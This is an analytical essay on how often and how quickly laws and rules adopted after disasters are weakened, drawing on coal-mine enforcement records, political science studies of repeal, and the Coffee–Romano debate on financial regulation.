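### When inspections and penalties fade

All of these dates are for the text of rules, so they don't show whether the rules were enforced. The well control waivers may be an example of non-enforcement. Very little research follows inspections or penalties through the years after a disaster. The best numbers come from audits and agency records, and some of the clearest are for coal mining.

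After an explosion killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia, in 1968, Congress passed a law in 1969 requiring federal inspectors to examine every underground coal mine completely at least four times a year. In 2007 the Labor Department's inspector general found that inspectors had missed required inspections at 107 of the country's 731 underground coal mines, or 15 percent, in fiscal year 2006. The auditors blamed a shortage of inspectors and managers who had not made the inspections a priority. The Sago disaster killed 12 miners in West Virginia in 2006, so a new accident did not immediately restore enforcement.

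The audit covers a single year, so it can't show whether inspections had declined steadily since 1969 or had only recently fallen behind. Enforcement recovered after the collapse of the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah in August 2007. The agency started a programme to complete every required inspection and reported a year later that it had done so.

Congress sharply raised penalties after Sago, and mining companies began to contest many more of them. By early 2010 about 16,000 cases were waiting for a decision, several times as many as before the increase, so the tougher penalties had slowed enforcement. The delay also affected a power that Congress gave inspectors in 1977 to order miners out of part of a mine if it had a "pattern of violations" and they found another serious one. Regulators counted only final violations, so a company could put off the sanction by contesting them. Regulators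 first used the power successfully in 2011, 33 years after it took effect and a year after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people.

Britain's offshore regime had a similar problem more than a decade after the safety case regulations came into force. HSE inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 and found that many companies were managing the maintenance of safety equipment poorly. The text of the regulations alone would not have shown this decline. But HSE found the problem itself, which suggests that companies' compliance had slipped more than the regulator's attention.

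Supervision hours at Silicon Valley Bank also fell by over 40 percent between seven and ten years after Dodd-Frank, although the pandemic explains part of the drop. Together these figures show that enforcement can lapse without any change to the law. They don't show how quickly it usually does, because the examples come from a few agencies and auditors tend to investigate where someone already suspects a problem. A fall in penalties could mean either that inspectors have become lenient or that companies have become safer. A good study would need the number of inspections per site for years before and after many disasters, and a comparison with industries that had none.

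The chemical rule may soon depend on enforcement in the same way. According to Spencer Fane, EPA says it will still require outside audits in enforcement cases and settlements even if it abolishes the general requirement for them. The number of plants audited would then depend on how many cases the agency brings, and it could bring fewer each year without proposing a rule or explaining why.

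## How often, and how soon, are laws and rules weakened?

Congress now makes more than eight thousand amendments to its statutes every year, but it repeals only about two major laws every three years. Neither number measures how often laws weaken, because many amendments are trivial, some make a law stricter, and a law can lose much of its effect without Congress touching it. A few political scientists have tried to measure the changes that fall between trivial amendment and repeal. They studied American federal laws of every kind, most of them unconnected with any disaster, so their results are best read as a baseline for the histories above.

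### Major repeals

Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, listed 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. No government publication lists repeals, so they searched old newspapers, reference books and histories written in each period (*Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws is as important as looking*, 2015). Their list includes the repeal of tax laws in the 1920s, the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and New Deal statutes in the 1990s. This method finds repeals that people argued about, but it could easily miss one that few people noticed deep in a spending bill.

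Calculating a hazard rate from the 89 repeals also requires the number of major laws that Congress could have repealed each year. If that number averaged 100, the rate would be 89 / (100 × 135), or about 0.7 percent a year. If it averaged 500, the rate would be about 0.1 percent. Both averages are guesses, but no plausible average seems to give a rate much above 1 percent.

Ragusa and Birkhead were more interested in what makes the rate rise and fall. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a treatment. It accounts for censored cases and estimates how much each circumstance raises or lowers the hazard.

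Party politics had the largest effect. Repeals were most likely when members of the majority party agreed with one another and the party had recently won control after a long time in the minority, and each condition strengthened the effect of the other. When Republicans took both chambers in 1995 after decades as the minority in Congress, a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity would have raised the probability of repeal by 208 percent, according to the model. That roughly triples the probability, but a law with a 1 in 200 chance of repeal would still have only a 3 in 200 chance. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

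The best-known repeal of those years came in 1999, when Congress removed the parts of the Glass-Steagall Act that kept ordinary banks from combining with securities firms. Congress had passed the act 66 years earlier, in 1933, after thousands of banks failed in the Depression. The act also created federal deposit insurance, which still exists.

A party's unity on the particular issue matters, as well as its overall unity. The Republican House held more than fifty votes to repeal all or part of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, between 2013 and 2016, but the party failed to repeal it after also winning the presidency. In their later book *Congress in Reverse*, Ragusa and Birkhead attribute the failure to Republican divisions over health care. Similar divisions may have limited how far Congress weakened Dodd-Frank, since the law it passed in 2018 was much narrower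 than the one the House had passed the year before.

Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed laws written for a war soon after the war ended. A rule written after an oil spill has no such natural end, because companies keep drilling.

### Amendments

Most of the changes described so far, such as the higher threshold in the 2018 banking law, would not count as repeals. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) instead examines amendments, and how long a significant law keeps the form its original supporters agreed on. It finds that laws are amended sooner if they were passed when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress, or when the House and Senate disagreed more. Strong, unified coalitions can write laws that are better protected from change. Later politics, court decisions and features of the law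 itself also affect how likely a law is to be amended.

Their definition of change includes strengthening as well as weakening. The double-hull requirement would count as changed if Congress made it stricter, so the rate at which laws change is only an upper limit on the rate at which they are weakened. In a follow-up project, described in a report on Grantome, a database of research grants, they looked at whether a law's original supporters or its opponents amend it, which is a sensible way to tell strengthening from weakening. They also found that less divisive and less complex laws last longer.

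These findings give mixed predictions for Dodd-Frank. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers in 2010, which should have made the law durable, but the Act was divisive and extremely complex, which should have made it fragile. The other three American statutes in the histories above do not all fit the findings either. Congress passed the flight-hours requirement under unified government and has not weakened it. It passed the double-hull and train-control requirements under divided government, but weakened only the train-control requirement. Four laws are too few to confirm or refute a statistical pattern, but they show that the pattern leaves much unexplained about whether a law lasts.

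Ragusa and Birkhead find that a wide gap between the House and the Senate when Congress passes a law makes that law easier to amend. If the gap opens later, it makes repeal less likely, because both chambers have to agree to repeal a law.

*The roots of legislative durability*, a doctoral dissertation by Whyman (2016), has the longest series. Using the US Code, the official collection of general federal statutes, she recorded by hand how long each of 268,935 provisions of federal law lasted from 1789 to 2012. The provisions that lasted longest had usually been through lengthy deliberation and several committees, and Congress had voted on them before the last moments of its session. Provisions also lasted longer if their bills were open to amendment on the floor or had no unrelated additions. How long a provision lasted also depended on later changes in party control and on how active a federal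 government the public wanted.

The repeal of the swaps push-out has lasted 12 years, though by that standard it should have been fragile, because Congress put it into an unrelated spending bill in the last weeks of a session.

The rate of weakening depends heavily on whether we count whole laws and rules or their individual provisions. Counted as a whole, the 2016 offshore well control rule was weakened after three years. Counted by provision, BSEE changed a fifth of the rule in 2019, so it weakened at most about 7 percent of the provisions a year over those three years. No later change has weakened any more of them, so the rate from 2016 to 2026 is at most about 2 percent a year.

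Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell instead tracked 2,059 federal programmes between 1971 and 2003. They found that a programme was more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created it. Programmes are easier to count than amendments, but counting them misses deep funding cuts. For example, Congress nearly halved the consumer bureau's funding limit in 2025, and such a study would still count the bureau as surviving.

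Although these studies use different units, they broadly agree that outright repeal is rare, smaller changes are common, and a law is at greater risk once its opponents have power. None of them was designed to measure weakening by itself, so they don't directly show how often or how soon post-disaster rules are weakened.

### Reversals after a change of president

Agency rules depend even more on elections. According to Davis Noll and Revesz, earlier presidents mostly stopped work on unfinished rules and then repealed a few finished ones through notice and comment. The first Trump administration also made heavy use of disapprovals under the Congressional Review Act, abeyances and suspensions, and it reached rules from as far back as 2015.

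Disapprovals are the easiest to count, because each one is a public law. In 2001 Congress overturned one rule, on repetitive-strain injuries at work, which the Labor Department had issued four months earlier. It overturned fourteen early in 2017 and two more by May 2018. Democrats overturned three in 2021. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service put the total at 43, which leaves 23 for Trump's second term.

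| President who took over from the other party | Rules overturned under the Congressional Review Act |
|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2001 | 1 |
| Barack Obama, 2009 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, 2017 | 16 |
| Joe Biden, 2021 | 3 |
| Donald Trump, 2025 | 23, by the 2026 count |

Davis Noll and Revesz expected both parties to copy the new tactics. They wrote in 2019 that if Democrats won the presidency and both chambers after Trump, the temptation to make the most of the Act would probably be "irresistible". Democrats did win all three, but they made fairly little use of the Act. One reason may be that a disapproval bars an agency from issuing a similar rule later, which is a bigger drawback for a party that wants agencies to regulate. The risk to a rule seems to depend on which party takes over, not just on a change of party.

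A difference of days can decide whether Congress is able to overturn a rule. In 2017 it could overturn rules issued on or after about May 16, 2016, by one Congressional Research Service calculation, and had until May 11, 2017 to act. BSEE had published the well control rule on April 29, 2016, about two weeks before the cutoff. If it had published three weeks later, Congress could have struck down the entire rule. The Arctic drilling rule came out that July, inside the period, and Congress did not overturn it. In practice, Congress can overturn only a limited number of rules, because a new Senate needs the same debating time to confirm the president's cabinet and other officials.

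Post-disaster rules are unusually exposed to changes of president. Davis Noll and Revesz estimate that a major rule takes two to three years or more to prepare. Lawsuits can take more than another year, and compliance deadlines can fall several years after that. EPA took nearly four years after the West explosion to issue a final chemical rule, and BSEE took six years after Deepwater Horizon to issue its main well control rule. A rule prompted by a disaster midway through a presidency will often become final near the end of that presidency and have its deadlines in the next. Davis Noll and Revesz concluded that a president now generally needs two terms to make regulatory policy last.

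Suspensions also make later weakening easier. In January 2017, within a week of Trump's inauguration, EPA delayed 30 final rules with a single notice. Courts struck down many of the administration's suspensions, but often only after the delays had made the rules easier to weaken. When EPA proposed in 2018 to rescind the chemical rule, it could count the full cost of compliance as a saving because the suspension had given companies a reason not to spend the money yet. Maltzman and Shipan write in a grant proposal that companies put off investing in compliance when they expect Congress to rescind or revise a law. If enough of them wait, few will have finished investing by the time opponents try to repeal the rule, so the expectation of repeal helps to bring it about.

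Most of the second Trump administration's changes to the rules in this account were still proposals in December 2026.

### Seventeen requirements and when they first weakened

A small calculation with the cases above shows how the measures work and how easily their values change. The table tracks each requirement from the date a government adopted it to its first weakening, or to December 2026 if it has not been weakened.

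| Requirement | Adopted | First weakening | Form | Years at risk | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statutes** | | | | | |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Jul 2010 | Dec 2014 | Partial repeal | 4.4 | Mostly in force |
| Automatic train control | Oct 2008 | Oct 2015 | Postponed deadline | 7.0 | In operation |
| Double hulls | Aug 1990 | None | | 36.3 | In force |
| 1,500 flight hours | Aug 2010 | None | | 16.3 | In force |
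| German reactor closures | Aug 2011 | Dec 2022 | Postponed deadline | 11.3 | Complete |
| Japanese age limit for reactors | Jun 2012 | May 2023 | Looser limit | 10.9 | In force, but looser |
| **Agency rules** | | | | | |
| Chemical accident rule | Jan 2017 | Jun 2017 | Postponed deadline | 0.4 | Largely restored, cuts proposed |
| Electronic train brakes | May 2015 | Sep 2018 | Repeal | 3.3 | Gone |
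| Offshore well control | Apr 2016 | May 2019 | Looser requirements | 3.1 | In force, partly restored |
| Arctic drilling | Jul 2016 | None | | 10.4 | In force, cuts proposed |
| Emergency equipment at US reactors | Mar 2012 | None | | 14.8 | In force |
| British offshore safety cases | Nov 1992 | Nov 2005 | Less frequent scrutiny | 13.0 | In force |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Sep 2014 | Oct 2019 | Narrowed scope | 5.1 | In force, but narrower |
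| Extra capital for G-SIBs | Jul 2015 | None | | 11.4 | In force, cut proposed |
| **Reorganisations** | | | | | |
| Split of the US offshore regulator | Aug 2011 | Jul 2026 | Reversal | 14.9 | Gone |
| British offshore safety moved to HSE | Apr 1991 | None | | 35.7 | In place |
| Independent nuclear regulator in Japan | Sep 2012 | None | | 14.3 | In place |

Several entries required judgment. A statute counts as weakened only when the legislature changes it, so train control is dated to 2015, although regulators had narrowed it in 2012. The liquidity ratio is dated to 2019, ignoring a small concession on municipal bonds in 2018. The chemical rule counts as weakened from when EPA postponed it, although a court later threw out the postponement. Proposals count only once they are final.

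Some of the most important failures are missing from the table. Regulators never wrote the Dodd-Frank pay rule, so it has no starting date. Nobody knows in which year federal inspectors first fell behind at coal mines, so that case has no end date. Each rule also appears only once. Otherwise, EPA's 2024 restoration of the chemical rule and BSEE's 2023 restoration of parts of the well control rule would each have started a new entry.

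### The rates

Weakenings divided by total years at risk give these hazard rates:

- Statutes: 4.4 + 7.0 + 36.3 + 16.3 + 11.3 + 10.9 = 86.2 years. Four weakenings give 4 / 86.2, or 4.6 percent a year.
- Agency rules: 0.4 + 3.3 + 3.1 + 10.4 + 14.8 + 13.0 + 5.1 + 11.4 = 61.5 years. Five weakenings give 5 / 61.5, or 8.1 percent a year.
- Reorganisations: 14.9 + 35.7 + 14.3 = 64.9 years. One reversal gives 1 / 64.9, or 1.5 percent a year.

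If those rates stayed constant, half the statutes would be weakened within about 15 years and half the agency rules within a little over eight. The figure for reorganisations would be about 45 years, but it is based on a single event, which is too few to estimate a half-life. The only American reorganisation in the group is the one that a secretary could reverse by order.

Statutes were weakened at a lower rate than agency rules, as one would expect, but the gap depends largely on one case. Double hulls supply 36 of the 86 years for statutes, and without them the rate for statutes would be 4 / 49.9, or 8.0 percent a year, almost the same as for agency rules. There are also so few events that the margin of error would be wide even if the cases were random samples. A standard 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 12 percent a year for statutes and from about 3 to 19 percent for agency rules.

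The cases here illustrate the method, but they are not a random sample, so they do not give a rate for post-disaster rules in general. Some are included because a reversal made them famous, which pushes the rate of weakening up, and others because they are well-known successes, which pushes it down. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without a full list of the rules that governments adopted after disasters, including forgotten ones.

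### What counts as weakening

The definition matters more than the kind of rule. The next table keeps the same seventeen requirements and changes only the event that stops the clock. When a definition excludes an event, the clock keeps running, so the years at risk rise as the number of events falls. (The clock for the German closures stops in April 2023, when the last reactor shut and nothing was left to weaken.)

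| | Any weakening | Any weakening except a postponed deadline | Full repeal or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes | 4 in 86.2 years, 4.6% | 2 in 97.8 years, 2.0% | 0 in 113.4 years |
| Agency rules | 5 in 61.5 years, 8.1% | 5 in 64.0 years, 7.8% | 1 in 106.9 years, 0.9% |
| Reorganisations | 1 in 64.9 years, 1.5% | 1 in 64.9 years, 1.5% | 1 in 64.9 years, 1.5% |

Under the broadest definition, ten of the seventeen requirements have weakened. Under the narrowest, only two have been repealed, the electronic brake requirement and the split of the offshore regulator, and the rate for agency rules falls by a factor of almost nine. It would also be reasonable to count the chemical rule as repealed in December 2019, when EPA rescinded most of it. That would double the narrowest rate for agency rules to 2.0 percent a year (two repeals in 99.9 years).

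Excluding postponed deadlines more than halves the rate at which statutes were weakened, because two of the four weakenings were delays. The German delay was trivial, but the DuPont derailment happened during the American one. Postponements can be ignored in a study of whether society eventually acted on a disaster, but they should count in a study of how well protected people were in a given year.

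No statute in the group was repealed, but the true repeal rate may still be above zero. Even at a rate of 2.6 percent a year, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no repeals in 113 years at risk, so the data can't confidently rule out lower rates. Ragusa and Birkhead's much larger list suggests that the true rate is well below 2.6 percent.

### How soon, and under whom

All seventeen government decisions are old enough for a simpler check that does not assume a constant rate of weakening. After five years, five of the six statutes, five of the eight agency rules and all three reorganisations had not been weakened. After ten years, the same was true of four statutes, four agency rules and all three reorganisations. Half of the agency rules had been weakened within about five years, sooner than the eight years a constant rate predicts, because the risk was concentrated at the start.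 Agency rules were weakened at a rate of 11 percent a year in their first six years (4 weakenings in 35.9 rule-years) and 4 percent a year afterwards (1 in 25.6). The six-year cutoff is convenient for these data, and another would give a somewhat different contrast.

Statutes showed the opposite pattern, with one weakening in 34.4 years at risk during the first six years and three in the 51.8 years after. Two of those three came around the time of a final deadline. Congress extended the train-control deadline about two months before it fell, and Germany extended the life of its last reactors within weeks of their closing date. A law with a distant deadline can look durable for years before its requirements start to cost money. Researchers who measure a rule's age only from its adoption will miss this, so it might be better to also measure from the day companies have to comply.

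Elections explain most of the timing for American agency rules. The Obama administration or independent regulators adopted all seven in the table while Obama was president. Counting each rule until it was first weakened, the seven spent a combined 23.6 years under Democratic presidents and 24.9 under Trump. Four were weakened, all under Trump between June 2017 and October 2019, which is a rate of 16 percent a year, compared with zero under Democratic presidents.

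If the party in power made no difference, the chance of all four weakenings falling in Trump's years would be (24.9 / 48.5) to the fourth power, or about 7 percent. That is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with what Davis Noll and Revesz documented across many more rules. The four weakenings are therefore closer to one event, a change of government that affected four rules, than to four independent events. An average rate of 8 percent a year describes neither period well, because a rule faced almost no risk in some years and a high risk in others.

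The three American rules that survived the first Trump term have also survived the second so far, although the administration has proposed cuts to two of them, the Arctic rule and the extra capital requirement for the largest banks. If both cuts had become final in December 2026, the number of weakenings among all agency rules would have risen from five to seven, and the rate from 8.1 to 11.4 percent a year.

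## Do reforms passed in a crisis fade, or do they pile up?

Legislatures seldom repeal post-disaster rules outright, but they and their agencies often weaken them. Two law professors have opposite theories about how this works in American finance. John Coffee of Columbia argues that reforms fade once the public stops paying attention. Roberta Romano of Yale argues that they pile up, because Congress adds rules after every crisis and rarely removes any.

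### Coffee's sine curve

Coffee starts from *The Logic of Collective Action*, in which the economist Mancur Olson explained why some groups organise and others don't. A few large banks each have a lot at stake in a regulation, so they pay for lobbyists. Millions of investors and depositors each have a little at stake, so most leave the work to somebody else. In ordinary years the banks therefore win most arguments about regulation.

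In a 2012 article, *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee describes how politicians see a chance in popular anger after a crash and take on the work of organising a scattered public. Congress passes a strict law. The anger then subsides, but the industry still has as much at stake as before. Regulators write the detailed rules hesitantly and enforce them timidly, and eventually Congress cuts back the statute. Coffee calls this cycle the "regulatory sine curve".

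He thinks rules against systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others, are especially easy to undo. Pension funds and unions usually speak for investors, but they may side with the banks here, because limiting risk can mean less lending and fewer jobs.

Coffee argued in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018) that the cycle of reform and retreat is old. His earliest example is Parliament's 1720 ban on companies without a royal charter. He presents it as a reaction to the collapse of the South Sea Company's shares, though Parliament passed it that June, before the collapse, and the company supported it. The ban lasted until railway promoters needed to raise large sums. The securities and banking laws that followed the crash of 1929 went nearly untouched for about half a century, until regulators and Congress loosened them in the 1980s. Dodd-Frank began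 to lose parts within a few years.

Coffee's wave can last anywhere from four years to a century, so it isn't much like a sine curve. This also makes the theory hard to refute, since a law that has survived for decades may just not have been rolled back yet. Coffee does offer reasons for the difference. The crash of 1929 produced vivid villains, and the new laws were clearly aimed at them. In 2008 the public hated bailouts but didn't care about the exact leverage ratio of a large bank, and the banks could promise that looser rules would make loans easier to get. This explanation is plausible, though he worked it out after seeing how long each law had lasted.

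At least one of Coffee's forecasts could have been proved wrong. In 2018 Congress left the Fed the power to stress-test banks with more than $100 billion in assets, and Coffee wrote that the Fed would probably use it only sparingly. A year later the Fed put most banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets in its least strict category, and Silicon Valley Bank failed before its first Fed stress test.

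### What happened to Sarbanes-Oxley

Coffee's other main case is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The Act created a board to oversee auditors. Section 404 required the managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls, the checks meant to keep a company's accounts accurate. Section 404(b) required an outside auditor to report on the managers' assessment.

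In 2004 the new board went further and told auditors to carry out a full audit of the controls themselves. Companies protested at the cost, and four commissioned reports called for changes, arguing that the Act burdened small companies and American capital markets. The board proposed a lighter standard in late 2006 and adopted it in 2007. Dodd-Frank permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from part (b) in 2010, and the JOBS Act of 2012, which was meant to help companies raise money, exempted many newly listed ones.

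The order of events fits Coffee's theory well. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 didn't reverse the trend. Romano, who wrote a history of the campaign against the Act in 2008, saw no renewed praise for it and no critics changing their minds.

But section 404(b) is weak evidence that lobbyists defeated the public interest. Coffee himself says it was unduly costly for smaller companies. Auditors had also been doing more than Congress had asked, so part of the retreat only brought practice closer to the statute. And one of the cuts came from Dodd-Frank, itself a crisis law, which neither theory would predict.

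Most of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is still in place. In *SOX After Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) found it largely intact, apart from significant changes to how regulators applied section 404. They explained that it remained easy to attack because researchers could estimate its direct costs but had no reliable way to measure benefits such as prevented fraud. Critics could therefore cite a figure for the costs, although Coates and Srinivasan thought that informed observers put the benefits at roughly the level of the costs or higher.

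At a House hearing in June 2025, Cunningham (2025) testified that the Act had "ossified into a costly compliance architecture" and asked Congress to reassess it, especially section 404(b). Coates (2025) defended the Act at the same hearing. A law that critics still call too rigid after 23 years has not faded much, so this part of the record fits Romano's view better.

### Romano's iron law

Romano's "iron law of financial regulation" begins with the same anger. Legislators want to be re-elected, so after a crisis they must be seen to act before anyone knows what caused it. They pass a strict law that probably contains some poorly suited provisions. According to *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), scholars who share this view call such statutes "bubble laws".

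The theories disagree about what happens next. Romano expects the law to last because a repeal can fail at many points in Congress, floor time is short, and regulators tend to prefer the rules they have. Companies that have paid to comply lose much of their reason to lobby for repeal, and strict rules may protect them from new competitors. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, said that regulation "acts as a bit of a moat around our business". The next crisis then adds more rules.

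Romano tested this in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (2024). She took three American banking crises from economists' lists: 1929 to 1933, 1984 to 1991 and 2007 to 2010. She then took the FDIC's list of the most important banking statutes and removed those not specifically about banks, which left 25 statutes from 1927 to 2010. She called a statute crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a crisis or within two years of its end. Ten statutes met this definition and fifteen did not.

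This filter removes Sarbanes-Oxley, which covers all listed companies, so Coffee's main example from before 2008 plays no part in Romano's test.

She first asked whether banking laws tend to pass around crises. The ten crisis laws cluster in time far more than chance would produce, while the other fifteen don't. That isn't surprising, because a law had to fall within a crisis window to count as crisis-driven. Her second method avoids this problem by pooling all 25 laws and comparing crisis years with other years. The results imply that Congress passed an important banking law in 10 of the 21 years during or just after a crisis (about 48 percent) and in 12 of the other 63 (about 19 percent).

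She then used restrictive words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" to measure the laws' obligations, and conditional words such as "if", "except" and "unless" to measure their complexity. The second measure is based on an analogy with computer code, where each "if" creates another path the program might take. For 20 of the laws, she could also estimate how much freedom Congress gave the agencies.

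| Average per statute | Crisis laws | Other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive words | 1,220 | 339 |
| Conditional words | 612 | 218 |
| Freedom given to agencies (0 to 1) | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The gap in agency freedom could easily be due to chance. The other two gaps pass the usual 5 percent test of significance, but only because Romano used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction she predicted. Under the more common two-tailed test, the probabilities would double to about 7 and 9 percent. The averages are also sensitive to single long laws. Dodd-Frank alone runs to 848 pages, and with only ten crisis laws, it probably raises their average length a good deal.

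Romano also counted the restrictive words in federal banking regulations from 1915 to 2015. The regulations contained 363 at the start of the Great Depression and 29,288 at the start of the 2007 crisis.

| Period | Growth in restrictive words, per year |
|---|---|
| Great Depression and its laws | 12.0% |
| 1961 to 1976, no banking crisis | 10.3% |
| Savings and loan crisis (from 1984) and its laws | 2.4% |
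| 2007 crisis and its laws | 10.8% |

In the year or two after a law passed, regulations grew 2.5 to 6.7 times as fast after crisis laws as after other laws. The number of regulations fell only briefly, most noticeably in the late 1990s, when Congress passed several loosening laws, and it passed its old peak within three years of the low point. Romano concludes that regulation has followed a ratchet, contradicting Coffee's sine curve.

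The table doesn't fully fit that conclusion. Banking rules grew almost as fast from 1961 to 1976 as after the two big crises, although Congress passed only one important banking law in those years. Romano reasonably concludes that agencies can add rules without new statutes. The savings and loan crisis closed more than 2,000 institutions, about four times as many as the crisis of 2007, but produced far less new regulation. She suggests that divided government may explain this, but she isn't satisfied with any of her explanations.

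Romano also found that the crises stand out from the long upward trend, while the years from 1961 to 1976 fall below it. Part of this pattern may come from using a straight line for the trend, because a straight line fitted to a curve that keeps getting steeper lies below the curve at both ends and above it in the middle. The Depression is near the beginning of her data, the 2007 crisis is at the end, and the 1960s and 1970s are in the middle. When she allowed the trend to bend, the two later crises still stood out but the Depression no longer clearly did.

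Romano's 2025 draft, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, examines why crisis laws regulate so heavily. The press covered banking at least ten times as much before Congress passed these laws as before it passed ordinary banking laws. The House restricted amendments to crisis bills more often, and committees held fewer hearings on them. Large, united Democratic majorities often passed them without needing Republican votes, while all but one of the ordinary laws had support from both parties.

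These findings pose a problem for her theory. Whyman's study of federal statutes found that provisions last longer after lengthy deliberation and open amendment, which crisis laws tend to lack. If both are right, crisis laws should be easier to undo than other laws, unless their size or the money companies spend on compliance makes up for the rushed drafting.

### Trebbi's objections

Francesco Trebbi, an economist at Berkeley, discussed Romano's paper at the Hoover Institution in February 2024. In his slides, *Discussion of Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (2024), he is friendly toward the paper but says its evidence is not conclusive.

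He questioned the choice of crises. A standard database lists twelve financial crises in the United States from 1915 to 2016, including currency and inflation crises, which together cover 32 of the 102 years. Romano uses three, but a general law about crises ought to hold for the others too. Agencies also take years to write rules, so measuring only the first year or two after a statute passes captures only some of its effect and may include the effects of older laws.

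Trebbi's more damaging objection is to measuring regulation by counting words. With two colleagues, he had built an index of what companies spend on staff who work on compliance. He compared it with a word count for oil and gas companies, which Congress deregulated in 2005 and President Obama regulated more tightly after the Deepwater Horizon spill. He concluded that the word count did not distinguish the loosening from the tightening. It was also misleading for credit card companies after a strict 2009 law, though it did reasonably well for hospitals after the Affordable Care Act. For banks, he pointed to an index that tracks four specific policies, including limits on opening branches and the separation of commercial from investment banking. That index does not show the rise Romano found, because Congress and the regulators dropped most of those restrictions from the 1980s on.

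Romano anticipates some of this in her paper, which she had revised days earlier. She admits that a short statute can impose a great deal and a long one can remove rules. She defends the word counts partly because they correlate with a compliance-cost index by Michael Simkovic and Miao Ben Zhang. Trebbi built his own index with Simkovic and Zhang, so both sides rely on closely related data. A correlation across many industries and years can hold even if the word count misses particular reversals, which are what matter in the dispute with Coffee.

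Trebbi also objected that Romano had not shown any crisis rule to be a bad fit. Regulators learn from a crisis, and complicated rules may be a sensible response to what they have learned. Romano says in the paper that growth in regulation is not necessarily a mistake. In her later draft, she also acknowledges that there is no accepted measure of a law's quality, and she studies how carefully Congress deliberated instead. Deliberation is a fair substitute, although a rushed law can still be good.

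### A century of newspaper coverage

Sami Mahmood, an economist in Singapore, measured something closer to Coffee's wave. Mahmood, in *Measuring Bank Regulations*, sorted American banking laws into those that tighten control over banks and those that loosen it. He then counted articles that mention each law in six large newspapers within five years of its passage, for 1926 to 2023. The index for a year is

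ln((articles on tightening laws + 1) / (articles on loosening laws + 1)).

If the papers ran 99 articles on tightening laws and 9 on loosening ones, the index would be ln(100 / 10), or about 2.3. Equal coverage gives zero, and more coverage of loosening laws gives a negative number.

The index jumps after each banking crisis. A calm period follows, then a wave of loosening. When Mahmood modelled the index together with bank failures, failures predicted tighter regulation soon afterwards, and loosening tended to precede a substantial rise in failures within about a decade. Looser lending rules were the strongest predictor of that rise, even after accounting for how fast credit was growing. He found similar patterns in five other English-speaking countries.

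This is the best statistical support for Coffee's timing, but Mahmood counts articles only within five years of a law's passage, so each jump has to end after about five years, whatever happens to the law. The waves of loosening are more informative because they appear only when Congress has passed loosening laws. The index also leaves out most of what agencies do on their own, such as the Fed's 2019 rules.

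The link between rollbacks and later crises is suggestive at best. Bank failures have risen sharply only four times in the American data, in the 1930s, the 1980s, around 2008 and in 2023. The 2018 Act came five years before the last of these, which is consistent with a link, but the Fed's review found that Silicon Valley Bank had other problems that the old rules would not have fixed.

Mahmood's explanation also differs from Coffee's. He suspects that long stability makes regulators complacent, even without lobbying. His statistics can't separate the two explanations, since both would lead to looser rules in quiet years. A 2013 law review article, *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, objects to the timing of the tightening as well, since strict new rules after a crash can reduce lending just when the economy needs more of it. It proposes tightening in good years, when, on either explanation,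 political pressure favors loosening.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

A rulebook can get longer while its strictest parts get weaker. In 2019 the Fed created four categories for large banks, which take more conditions and exceptions to describe than one category would, so a word count would probably show more complexity. The offshore drilling revision of the same year added 33 provisions while it loosened others. Some complexity comes from exemptions, although Romano treats it as a sign of heavier regulation.

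Her regulatory data also end in 2015, so they include the early Dodd-Frank rules but miss the 2018 Act, the 2019 rules and everything since. They therefore can't show whether the strictness added after 2010 survived, which Coffee doubts. Adding the missing years would not help much without a better measure of strictness than words.

A better test would track what a rule requires, such as the capital a bank must hold or the number of companies that must pay for an audit. Researchers would need the figure before the crisis, at the rule's strictest point, and just before the next crisis. Coffee is right if the figure falls most of the way back, and Romano is right if it stays well above the starting point, so that each low is higher than the last.

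The Glass-Steagall Act partly supports both Coffee and Romano, since Congress repealed its separation of commercial from investment banking but kept its deposit insurance. On Dodd-Frank, their views are closer than their slogans suggest. Coffee wrote in 2018 that the rules on bank trading, capital and leverage were still clearly better than those before the Act, and Romano allows that ordinary laws sometimes loosen regulation a little. So far Dodd-Frank seems to have been loosened but not undone, and it is unclear how much further the loosening will go.

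They do disagree about what the largest companies want. On Romano's account, big banks that have paid to comply should be content with the rules. The 2018 Act is consistent with this, since most of its relief went to banks with less than $250 billion in assets. But large banks fought the 2023 capital plan hard, and the 2026 proposals would lower the capital that the biggest ones must hold. The type of cost may explain the difference. A compliance system is mostly a one-time expense, and it keeps out rivals who have not paid for one. Capital requirements cost a bank money every year, so it always has a reason to fight them.

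The accounts also imply different timing. In Coffee's account, the retreat begins when the public loses interest, and he points out that Congress had started loosening financial rules by 2012, long before Trump took office. The partial repeal of the swaps provision in 2014, also under Obama, fits his account. The agency rules in the previous section changed with elections instead, and all four American weakenings came under Trump. Perhaps fading attention matters more for statutes, because changing them takes votes from both parties or a bill that nobody wants to block, while elections matter more for rules that an administration can rewrite alone. There are too few cases to be confident of that.

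### Beyond finance

Almost all this evidence is about banks. Romano chose them partly because they are easier to study, and she expects Congress to react in much the same way to environmental disasters. But few researchers have tried to measure whether the resulting rules last as she predicts.

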